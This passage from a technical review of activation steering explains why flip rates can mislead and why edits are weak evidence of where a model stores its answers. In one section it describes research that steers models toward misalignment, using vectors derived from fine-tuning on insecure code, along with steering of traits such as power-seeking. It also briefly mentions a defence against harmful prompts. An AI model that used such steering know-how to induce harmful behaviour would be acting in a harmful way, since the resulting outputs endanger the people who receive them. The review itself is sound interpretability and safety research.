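The closest work, *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024), is by an overlapping team. It studied the same conflict between prompt and memory in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma-2 9B. The prompts included an instruction to follow the context or ignore it, and a model got credit only if its greedy output was right under both instructions. In each model, the team found a single direction in one layer that controls the choice. They located it in a fine-tuned model, but it also worked in versions without that fine-tuning. Although editing this direction is a vector edit, it affects only one layer, so it is far sparser in location than scalars spread over the whole model.

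In *SEAL*, Lee, Seok and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence that scalars work at a larger scale. They used 50 synthetic examples to train one scalar per attention head, to help models of 7 to 13 billion parameters find a number in a long text. With inputs of 31,000 tokens, this raised LongChat-7B's accuracy from 32% to 80%. Training a separate scalar for every channel (4,096 per layer instead of 32) raised it to 88%, though one scalar per head did better at some shorter lengths. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 42.5% to 42.3% with one scalar per head and 42.2% with one per channel.

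Finer control does not always help. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence against harmful prompts, using one factor per head blocked about as many attacks as using one per dimension, and preserved slightly more of the models' normal behaviour.

The main evidence against relying on scaling comes from Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*. They adapted models to new tasks from 200 examples by both rescaling and shifting the outputs of attention heads. When they tested the two operations separately, shifting consistently helped more. Their goal was task accuracy rather than a flip between two tokens, and a task the model can't yet do well may need information that rescaling can't supply. Their sparsity penalty is also closer to defining minimality as editing few locations. Each head has one gate for its shift and one for its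 rescaling, and the penalty is the expected number of open gates, regardless of how many entries each gate controls.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the multiplicative edit to individual dimensions of an activation, at most 100 of them, and reports better results than methods that edit whole blocks. In one test on yes-or-no questions, scaling a single dimension of one attention head raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, while a method that edited the whole head reached 73.7%. That dimension was the best of 32 tried in the head, so part of its lead may be luck.

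*Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the L1 penalty with a hard limit on the number of edited neurons, meaning single dimensions of attention-head outputs. With 64 neurons, average accuracy on two groups of six tasks ranged from 86% to 98% across three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The unedited models' accuracy was between 1% and 28%. Choosing the neurons once and scaling them all by one shared factor gave 53% to 74%. Jointly refining the choice of neurons and their individual strengths produced the rest of the gain, which was less than half of the total for every model and group of tasks.

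Ernst and colleagues trained with cross-entropy because it rewards a high probability for the correct token. If they had rewarded only that token's logit, an edit could have succeeded by raising many logits at once. Their accuracy score also depends on the correct token ranking first, so an edit like Edit B would score zero.

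## How large and unnatural edits earn high scores

The definition of a flip uses only the logit differences with and without the edit. An edit that moves an activation by 1% of its length therefore scores the same as one that triples its length, provided both change the sign. If the flip rate rises with edit strength, an experimenter who picks the setting with the most flips will pick a strong edit.

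The size of an edit does not determine whether it is unnatural. Replacing a whole activation with the one from a different prompt may be a very large edit, but the result is an activation that the model does produce. A small edit can create a combination of values that no input produces, which is called an off-distribution activation. The later layers never received such activations during training, so their response may involve parts of the model that play no role in ordinary predictions.

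### A small network with a silent unit

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. An activation of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, feeds three hidden units:

- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

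The network adds the three units and outputs class A if the total is above zero, or class B if it is zero. Each class has two natural activations. The edit is the mean of class A minus the mean of class B, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Taking this difference is a common way to compute a steering vector.

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
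| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, edited | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit turns both class B inputs into class A, so its flip rate is 100%. In case 1, the flip comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. In case 2, the flip goes through unit 1, and all three units take the same values as they do for the first class A input. The vector therefore reproduces the network's ordinary way of recognising class A in case 2 but not in case 1, and the flip rate does not show this difference.

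Measuring lengths would not expose the problem. The edit's length is 0.87, less than the distance of 1 between the class B activation in case 1 and either class A activation. After the edit, that activation has a length of 1.32, within the natural range of 1 to 1.41. In the same network, an edit about seven times as long as the mean difference can be harmless. Adding (2, 0, 5, −3) to any activation leaves all three units unchanged.

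Grant and colleagues test the case 1 flip by moving the edited activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations. The flip disappears, which they take as confirmation that it depended on leaving the natural range. But the same projection moves both edited activations to the mean of class A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the network's total is zero. The projection therefore also removes the case 2 flip, and the network does not classify even the mean of class A as class A.

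Another safeguard they mention is to list the units that become active after an edit but never on natural inputs. This works better in the example, since it flags case 1 and clears case 2. It is harder to apply to most language models because their feed-forward units use smooth activation functions instead of a hard cut-off at zero. Few units ever output exactly zero, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold for counting a unit as active.

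### A change that appears only in another context

An edit can also prepare a failure that its test prompts never trigger. To show this, Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class and a number c that comes from the context:

- score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- score for B = 0.25
- score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

The network outputs the class with the highest score, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. After the edit, the class B input in case 1 has only unit 3 active, at 0.5. This gives A and B scores of 0.25 each and C a score of c − 0.5. The network therefore outputs A if c is at most 0.75 and C if c is larger.

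None of the natural class A or B inputs produces C until c passes 1.25. The edited input in case 2 has the same limit, because its hidden units match those of a natural input. If c stayed below 0.75 in every test prompt, the two flips would look equally successful, but only the flip through the silent unit would fail in other contexts.

Grant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every context. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution and checking whether its effect depends on context. To check context dependence in steering, one could repeat the flip test with different text before the question, since that text changes what the later layers combine with the edit.

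### Harmless deviations and measured ones

The vector (2, 0, 5, −3) is harmless because it lies in the null space of the next layer's weights, the set of changes that those weights turn into zero. Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any later computation. A change is behaviourally null for a set of activations if adding it to any of them leaves the output unchanged.

Suppose a later layer uses only the sign of some quantity b, and b is usually large when another quantity a is large. Copying a small positive b into an activation where a is large creates a pair of values that never occur together. Because b is still positive, the output stays the same. The edit could undermine a claim about the steps inside the later computation, since those may respond to the new value before their effects cancel, but it does not undermine a claim about which quantities affect the output.

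To see how common such deviations are, Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three methods:

- adding mean-difference vectors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct
- replacing activations in the same model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions
- swapping learned subspaces between inputs with Boundless DAS, a variant of distributed alignment search, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model

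They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that points in one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, altered activations were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. This shows that deviations are widespread, but not that the methods' conclusions are wrong, because some of the distance could be harmless, as with (2, 0, 5, −3).

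Their remedy, the counterfactual latent loss, gives each edited activation h′ a natural target t. The target is the average of natural activations that already have the properties the edit should produce. The loss is

½‖h′ − t‖² − ½ cos(h′, t)

Training can use this loss alone or add it to the usual objective for the output. On a synthetic task with ten classes, training on the output alone left an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two dimensions that determined the class. A version of the new loss restricted to those dimensions reduced this to 0.007. Interchange intervention accuracy barely changed, from 0.997 to 0.999, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

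Alignments that stayed closer to natural activations also tended to transfer better to classes outside the training set. Across 30 trained alignments, regressing accuracy on those classes against the distance in training gave a slope of −0.34 and explained 73% of the variance. At that slope, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would correspond to a gain of only a little under one percentage point. In the Llama-based model, small weights on the loss reduced the distance without lowering accuracy, but the transfer results come only from the synthetic task.

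Averaging natural activations does not always give a good target. In the ReLU network, the average for class A is the point with a total of zero, so an edit that reached it exactly would not flip any answers. Averaging separately within each case would avoid this, but the experimenter would have to know the cases in advance. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller deviation lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

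### A successful swap along the wrong direction

Swapping part of an activation between two inputs can create a new route to the answer, even though it seems safer than adding an arbitrary vector because every number in the swap comes from a natural run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows this with a linear network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the third alone determines the output.

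Take x = 1 as the original input and 5 as the source, and copy only the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The two hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
2. The component of this difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the original activation gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the whole input had changed.

The third entry, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The first entry differs between the inputs but has no effect. The second does have an effect, but it is the same for both inputs. The chosen direction combines the first two entries, so a difference in the first activates the second. The edit is only half as long as the natural difference between the two activations.

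The researchers found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, so that copying it from a sentence with the opposite order would make the model prefer the wrong name. They did this in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and in the residual stream after that layer. In the table, a 100% reduction means that the logit difference fell to zero.

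| What the swap copies | Average reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

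In the feed-forward block, the disconnected part of the direction is the component that the block's output weights map to zero. This part has no effect by itself, but removing it from the direction eliminates most of the direction's effect. Copying the block's entire activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The researchers conclude that the learned direction activates a pathway that the block does not normally use, and they call the result an interpretability illusion. For the residual stream, they define the disconnected part as the component that three attention heads, known to copy the name, cannot read. Removing that component makes much less difference.

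### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who defend the criticised method, object to this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these are facts about how networks distribute information, and that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. In the copying network, the third entry alone is the obvious faithful direction. Its connected part, which affects the output, is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using that vector in the swap changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which keeps only 20% of the effect.

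That figure depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. The original test copies everything along the line defined by the connected part, which amounts to rescaling the vector to length 1. The output is then 5 again and the faithful direction passes, but so does the supposedly illusory direction, because its connected part lies on the same line. So in this network, the test cannot separate the two directions with rescaling, and without rescaling the wrong one does better, keeping 40% of its effect.

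Both sides accept that the toy example has limits. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* notes that if the hidden layer were rotated, the illusory direction would play the role of the faithful one. In a real transformer, an equivalent rotation would have to mix a feed-forward block's activations with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. They regard a direction that flips 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, regardless of its effect on the average logit difference. The original researchers reply, in effect, that several components share this task, so a component that closes nearly half the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. In a separate experiment on factual statements in GPT-2 XL, the original researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and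 colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may have learned only to produce one answer.

Comparing the edit with the whole activation gives stronger evidence than removing the disconnected part, because the comparison doesn't depend on how anyone splits or rescales the direction. If copying everything in the block moves the logit difference by −8%, a 46.7% reduction from one direction cannot be the block's usual net contribution. Whether or not "illusion" is the right name for this, a steering edit can change the output without showing that the model ordinarily uses the same route.

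### When a part does more than the whole

In the table's residual stream results, the learned direction also has a larger effect than the whole activation, reducing the logit difference by 140.7% compared with 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. If an activation is split into parts at right angles to one another, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole activation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

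By this arithmetic, the remainder of the feed-forward activation must push back by about 55 percentage points. Grant and colleagues give a simple case of such cancellation. Suppose that the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

decides the answer, and that h₁ and h₂ are always equal on natural inputs. Swapping only h₂ from (3, 3, −1, −1) into (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and changes y from 1 to −1. This is exactly the source's value, although h₃ and h₄, which normally settle the answer, have not changed.

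Grant and colleagues consider perfect balance of this kind unlikely. A learned direction needs only partial cancellation, and Tanyel and Ayvaz found that trained directions often rely on it. Just before the output, swapping the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with cross-entropy on film-review sentiment moved the answer three times as far as this full swap did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

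Cross-entropy keeps rewarding a larger effect after the answer has flipped. Replacing it with a squared error that targets the effect of the real input change removed most of the excess effect across fourteen models. The same replacement would suit steering studies that claim to reproduce a natural change. Limiting the length of an edit isn't enough, because a swap along one direction can never be longer than the natural difference it comes from, and these swaps still exaggerated that difference's effect.

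### How preference and utility change with strength

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate the choice between two answers from the model's ability to give either. For each question, they take one completion that expresses a trait and a matching one that expresses its opposite. They write the probability of each as a shared factor u, which they call utility, times a preference share. The two shares sum to 1:

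- P(positive) = u × s
- P(negative) = u × (1 − s)

The ratio of these probabilities does not depend on u. Its logarithm is the preference log-odds, ln[s/(1 − s)], which therefore do not measure any loss of utility, however severe. The probabilities sum to u, which gives the utility log-odds, ln[u/(1 − u)]. For single-token answers, the preference log-odds are the logit difference and u is the answer mass, so Edit B in the Warsaw example lowers the utility log-odds from 1.0 to −11.9.

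The algebra works for any two probabilities, but using their sum to measure the model's competence rests on an assumption. The assumption is reasonable when only two answers are acceptable. For a restaurant review, the sum covers only two exact texts, so a fluent review with different wording counts as lost utility. The score can still detect a collapse, but it may also fall when the model only changes its style.

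Xu and colleagues tracked both measures in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using steering vectors and two kinds of weight change. The tasks covered psychopathy, power-seeking and ten general concepts. The preference log-odds typically rose almost linearly at low strengths, then curved and levelled off. The utility log-odds peaked near zero strength, fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, and eventually stabilised.

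They explain the curves by supposing that natural activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, and that later layers process an activation less reliably the further it is from the surface. In their model, a decay factor D(m) falls as the strength m moves the activation away:

- preference log-odds = (αm + β)D(m) + b
- utility log-odds = β′D(m) + b′

These formulas fit closely, with R² above 0.95 in most settings, but this supports the surface less than the high R² suggests. The decay factor alone has six adjustable numbers, three for each sign of m, and the distance to the surface is inferred, not measured. Many other mechanisms could produce smooth curves of the same shape.

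*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* gives a simpler reason for the levelling off. If an edit adds a vector to the residual stream at every position, the vector eventually outweighs everything else in the stream as the strength increases. The final normalisation removes the vector's length but keeps its direction, so the logits approach fixed values that depend on the steering vector and no longer on the prompt.

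Such an edit can get a perfect flip rate even though the model has stopped responding to the questions. If every eligible item starts at "no", the target is "yes" and the limiting logits favour "yes", the edit flips every item. The two-sided test does not catch this in the many current models that use root-mean-square normalisation, because the limiting logits have their signs reversed at negative strength, so the edit would favour "no" on every item. Mixing in items that should stay at "no" would expose the failure, as would printing the answers to a few unrelated prompts.

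At low strengths, the same paper finds that the loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength. The shift in the logit difference is roughly proportional to strength in this range, so doubling the strength doubles the shift but quadruples the damage. A weak edit can do almost no damage, while the extra strength needed to flip the last few items does far more. The researchers derived the quadratic growth for a simplified model and observed a similar curve near zero in real transformers.

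### Gates and objectives that count quality

A quality gate counts an intended change only if the output is still usable. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) used one in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, a study of steering vectors that cause harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and added the difference to the original model as it ran. They counted a response as misaligned only if it was judged harmful and, in a separate judgement, scored above 50 for coherence.

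With this gate, the measured rate of misalignment rose with strength at first, then fell at higher strengths as the output degenerated. Anyone who tested only a very strong edit might have concluded that the vector was fairly safe. The combined rate cannot show whether the model became less harmful or only less coherent, so it helps to report the share of responses that pass each judgement as well as the share that pass both.

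Gates check an edit's quality after training, but the training objective can include quality too. Xu and colleagues' SPLIT method adds a hinge on the preference log-odds to the ordinary language-modelling loss on both completions. The hinge penalises too small a margin between the two, while the language-modelling terms keep both probable. An edit that moved nearly all the probability to other text would incur a large loss, even if it met the margin.

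In six comparisons on the ten general concepts, SPLIT always scored best on expressing the concept. On a combined score that also covered fluency and following instructions, it was best in four, and RePS, an existing trained method, was slightly ahead in the other two. For steering vectors in Gemma, SPLIT's combined score was 1.65 out of 2, slightly above RePS at 1.56 and far above a simple difference of means at 1.06.

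### Constraining an edit's length and direction

Some steering methods rotate an activation toward a target direction and keep its length fixed. This prevents the edit from making the activation abnormally long, but it can do damage of its own. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two factors in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters:

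h′ = κ‖h‖ × [γs + √(1 − γ²) v]

Here s is the concept's direction, v is the direction of the rest of the activation, and both have length 1. The number γ sets the cosine between the edited activation and s, and κ scales the edited activation's length.

At γ = 0.7, the strongest setting, making the activation 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in every test. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. At high strengths, modest increases in length reduced it by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the intended effect. The classifier results alone would seem to favour keeping the length fixed, because classifiers could identify the concept from the activation's direction almost as well as from the full activation, but hardly at all from its length.

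The formula suggests one reason. At γ = 0.7 and a fixed length, the part of the activation unrelated to the concept shrinks to 71% of the total length, a loss of about 29% if it made up nearly all the activation before the edit. Lengthening the activation by 20% brings that part back to 86% of the original total, and restoring it fully would take an increase of about 40%. Aparin and Gaintseva tried increases only up to 20%, so a longer activation might have done better.

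Letting an edit lengthen the activation may help because a fixed length leaves too little room for other information, according to one proposal. But normalisation cancels the extra length, as it does for scalar edits to the residual stream, so the benefit may instead come from making later layers' updates relatively smaller. MAT-Steer did better with the original length restored, so length is a setting worth testing.

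An edit's direction matters as well as its length. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the edit that reaches a required cosine with the target at the lowest cost, where

cost = (h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

The matrix Σ averages the products of activation entries over a sample of text, so the penalty is higher for movement along directions where ordinary activations have large components. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the correlation between this penalty and accuracy was stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. At equal steering success, the method kept accuracy up to 20% higher than simple vector addition.

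This penalty protects information that the model often uses, but it doesn't keep activations natural. Suppose the typical size of an activation is 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another. The penalty for moving one unit is 4 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, so the method moves along the second. But one unit is twice the typical size along the second axis and only half the typical size along the first, so a method that avoided unusual activations would move along the first. An edit could therefore have a low penalty and still activate a hidden pathway, so it makes sense to record its distance from natural activations separately.

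### Comparing edits at the lowest strength that flips an item

Comparing two edits at a strength of 1 is unfair if one vector is much longer than the other. Suppose ten items all start with a logit difference of −4, and each edit shifts the difference in proportion to its strength.

| | Vector P | Vector Q |
|---|---|---|
| Length at strength 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Shift at strength 1 | 6 logits | 3 logits |
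| Flip rate at strength 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Strength needed to reach a tie | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Length of the edit at that strength | 5.3 | 2.7 |

P has the higher flip rate at strength 1, but Q needs an edit only half as long to change the same answers. Researchers can make this comparison on real items by increasing the strength in small steps and recording where each item first flips. A search that repeatedly halves the interval is riskier, because an answer may flip at one strength and flip back at a higher one. Items that never flip need to stay in the results, recorded as above the highest strength tested, because dropping them would make an edit that works only on easy items look better than it is.

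The length of the edit vector is a convenient way to compare two edits that act at the same place in the model. It is less useful across layers, where activations differ in size. At the lowest strength that flips each item, researchers can also record the answer mass, the KL divergence and the distance from natural activations. They can then rank two edits that flip the same items by how much damage each does. If the application needs a margin, the search should continue until the logit difference reaches it, since the first flip is only just past a tie.

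This procedure uses each item's labelled answers to find that item's threshold, so it can measure an edit but doesn't provide a rule for choosing a strength in deployment. For that, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests first excluding strengths at which the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt. From the remaining strengths, the experimenter picks the one with the largest intended effect that keeps the loss on ordinary text within a set budget. Raj's results with benchmark budgets show why that strength should be tested again on new data.

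## What a successful flip does and does not show about the model

Using the weakest edit that flips an item makes it less likely that the flip comes from damage to the model, but it does not establish that the model stores its answer where the researcher edited. Experiments since 2023 suggest that a flip by itself is weak evidence for that conclusion, which many studies have drawn.

### The inference from an edit to a location

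Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, describe the usual procedure. A heuristic suggests a place in the model, such as an attention head. Researchers run the model on some inputs, edit the activations at that place and look at the new outputs. If the behaviour changes as they predicted, they count this as evidence that the place is responsible for it. For a flip, the argument runs:

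1. An edit at this place changed the answer from London to Warsaw, as predicted.
2. If the place encodes the answer, a suitable edit there will change it.
3. If the place does not encode the answer, an edit there will not change it.
4. So the place encodes the answer.

Almost everything depends on premise 3. In terms of probability, a flip multiplies the odds that the place encodes the answer by

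P(flip | place encodes it) / P(flip | place does not encode it)

If edits succeed 95% of the time at places that encode the answer and 5% of the time elsewhere, a flip is 19 times as likely at a place that encodes the answer. If they succeed 90% of the time elsewhere, it is only 1.06 times as likely, so the flip is almost no evidence that the place encodes the answer. Researchers can estimate the success rate elsewhere only by editing other places. At a linear final layer, premise 3 is false, because a large enough edit can reverse the ranking of almost any two tokens.

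One defence of flip tests is that a successful edit is necessary, though not sufficient, evidence that the model uses the edited place to produce its answer. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) takes this view of a related test, in which researchers swap activations between inputs. If no edit at a place can change the answer, it is hard to argue that the model uses that place to produce it, so a flip test can eliminate bad hypotheses.

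A failed edit counts against a hypothesis only if the search for a good edit was thorough. An edit can fail because the researcher picked a poor direction or because another component compensated for the change. But a more thorough search is also more likely to find a successful edit at a place in the model that has nothing to do with the answer, which makes success weaker evidence for the hypothesis.

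"Encodes" can also mean several things. The weakest sense Wang and Veitch consider is only that some edit at a location in the model can change the behaviour, which a flip shows by definition. The strongest is that the location is unique, or at least necessary. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads would require the strongest sense, because otherwise a change elsewhere could alter the behaviour without affecting those heads.

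### Early evidence from edits to stored facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the places that seem to hold a fact are the best places to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, the kind of restoration test that Zhang and Nanda studied, adding noise to the subject's name and using probability as the score. They then used ROME, which edits the weights of one feed-forward block, to make the model give a false answer, such as saying that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

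On average, ROME achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful on facts that tracing had located there more strongly (correlation −0.13), and in most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

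Scores were so close to the maximum that little variation was left for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and three other editing methods. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but the tracing results still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

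They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. An edit at one layer may override information that the model has built up in others. They think tracing shows where a model carries information as it runs, which is a different question from where an edit would best change the output, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong.

Those experiments changed weights, whereas Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, changed activations just after the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors. Fort trained a perturbation to make the model output a random string of tokens, which the model could not have stored at that point. An attack succeeded if the model's most probable continuation matched the whole string exactly.

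By editing one token's activation, Fort could dictate about 24 output tokens in Pythia-70m and 128 in Pythia-1.4b, succeeding in half of the attempts. In the main experiments, the prompt contained only edited tokens, but putting up to 100 unedited tokens between the edit and the output made no visible difference in Pythia-70m. The loss did not penalize the size of the perturbation, so these edits may have been very large.

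A flip requires little of this control, measured in bits. In Pythia-1.4b, one token's activation contains 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits. Choosing between two answers takes 1 bit, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes 15.6 bits and choosing 128 tokens takes about 2,000 bits.

Fort also trained single perturbations to work on several prompts at once, each with its own target, and found that the controllable length was inversely proportional to the number of prompts. If this held far beyond the eight prompts Fort tried, an edit at one token could encode an arbitrary choice between two answers for each of about 2,000 prompts. That is a large extrapolation, but it is a good reason to distrust a flip rate measured on the prompts used to train the edit.

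### Truthfulness in sixteen attention heads

Wang and Veitch's evidence for one location looked strong until they found that editing other locations worked equally well. They repeated an earlier study of truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. They used TruthfulQA, a dataset of 817 questions, each with several true and false answers.

For each head, they trained a linear probe to classify answers as true or false from the head's activations, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. At each selected head, they first tried a heuristic edit, adding the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones, scaled by how much activations normally vary in that direction. Language models trained as judges scored the generated answers for truthfulness and informativeness. The main measure was the product of the two average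 scores, so a model that always declined to answer would do badly.

As a control, they applied the same procedure to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

However, the comparison was flawed because the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the edits. At a head where the probe does poorly, the difference between the two averages may be mostly noise, which would make the edit poor too. A better edit at the same head might still work. An accurate probe doesn't guarantee a good edit either. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that a direction that detects a concept can suppress it when added to the activations.

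Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Their objective compares a true answer y⁺ with a false one y⁻:

loss = (log { [p′(y⁺)/p′(y⁻)] / [p(y⁺)/p(y⁻)] } − 1/(2τ))²

The logarithm is the log odds ratio from CausalGym, applied here to whole answers. The tested values of τ, from 0.1 to 0.5, set target shifts from 5 down to 1. Unlike a hinge loss, the squared term also penalises shifts beyond the target.

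If o is the list of all 32 heads' outputs in a layer, the edit is

o′ = o + (a·o)b

Both vectors are learned during training, and b is zero except at the chosen heads. The dot product a·o sets the strength of the edit for each input.

| Heads edited | Heuristic edit | Trained edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 with the best probes | clear improvement | about as good as training all heads |
| 16 at random | often no noticeable effect | often as good as the 16 with the best probes |

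The same random sets had done badly with the heuristic edit. Wang and Veitch conclude that success at the selected heads was no evidence that truthfulness is located there.

### One head at a time

An edit to sixteen heads might have enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit for each. For five heads, the edit was as effective as training the whole model, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. Because several heads worked equally well, the result rules out a single privileged location.

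Five out of 24 is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 40%. If the same share held across the model, about 200 heads would work. But 19 of the 24 did not do as well, so the choice of head matters for steering. If none of the random heads encodes truthfulness, success at a single head is still weak evidence that this head does, and could raise the odds by a factor of up to 4.8.

The edits are also less local than they appear. They add information only through the chosen heads, but the vector a can respond to every head in the layer, so an edit at one random head might use information about truthfulness from the other 31. Repeating the test with a fixed strength, or restricting a to the chosen heads as well, would show how much that information helped.

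The heads with the best probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the model's probabilities for prewritten answers, but the advantage was smaller than with the heuristic edits. Wang and Veitch explain that an edit can make a true answer more probable than a false one while leaving both too improbable for the model to generate. The selected heads may therefore have a special role in what the model "knows" but not in what it generates, though Wang and Veitch caution that their results are not rigorous evidence even for this. The probes may also have favoured these heads simply because they learned to separate the same kind of prewritten answers.

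Wang and Veitch also argue that edits alone cannot provide evidence for localization in general. Their example shows that premise 3 does not always hold, but it covers only one model and one broad trait. A flip could be better evidence of localization when the target is a narrow fact and trained edits at random places in the model fail.

### A perfect score in an untrained model

Researchers can also test a whole hypothesis about how a model reaches its answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search for this purpose. On indirect object identification, the hypothesis might be that the model first records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, then uses that record to choose a name. The test has four steps:

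1. Run the model on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Apply an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges each activation so that certain entries stand for the recorded pattern.
3. Copy those entries from the source into the base, then reverse the map to get an ordinary activation.
4. Let the model finish, and check whether it gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the causal model's prediction. The map between the model's activations and the causal model's variables is trained by gradient descent, so it has some of the same freedom to fit the target answers as a trained steering edit.

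Geiger and colleagues limited the map to rotations and tested it on untrained networks as a check. Training the map could not raise accuracy above chance in small networks, but it did in networks orders of magnitude wider than their 16-number input, because there was more random structure to exploit.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, the test cannot reject any algorithm that solves the task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

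- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order
- the network itself solves the task

The second assumption means that an activation retains enough information to identify its input. The third means that there is always an activation that would give the predicted answer. An unrestricted map can therefore act like a lookup table, sending each swapped combination back to an activation that gives the predicted answer. The network passes every test, regardless of the steps it ordinarily follows.

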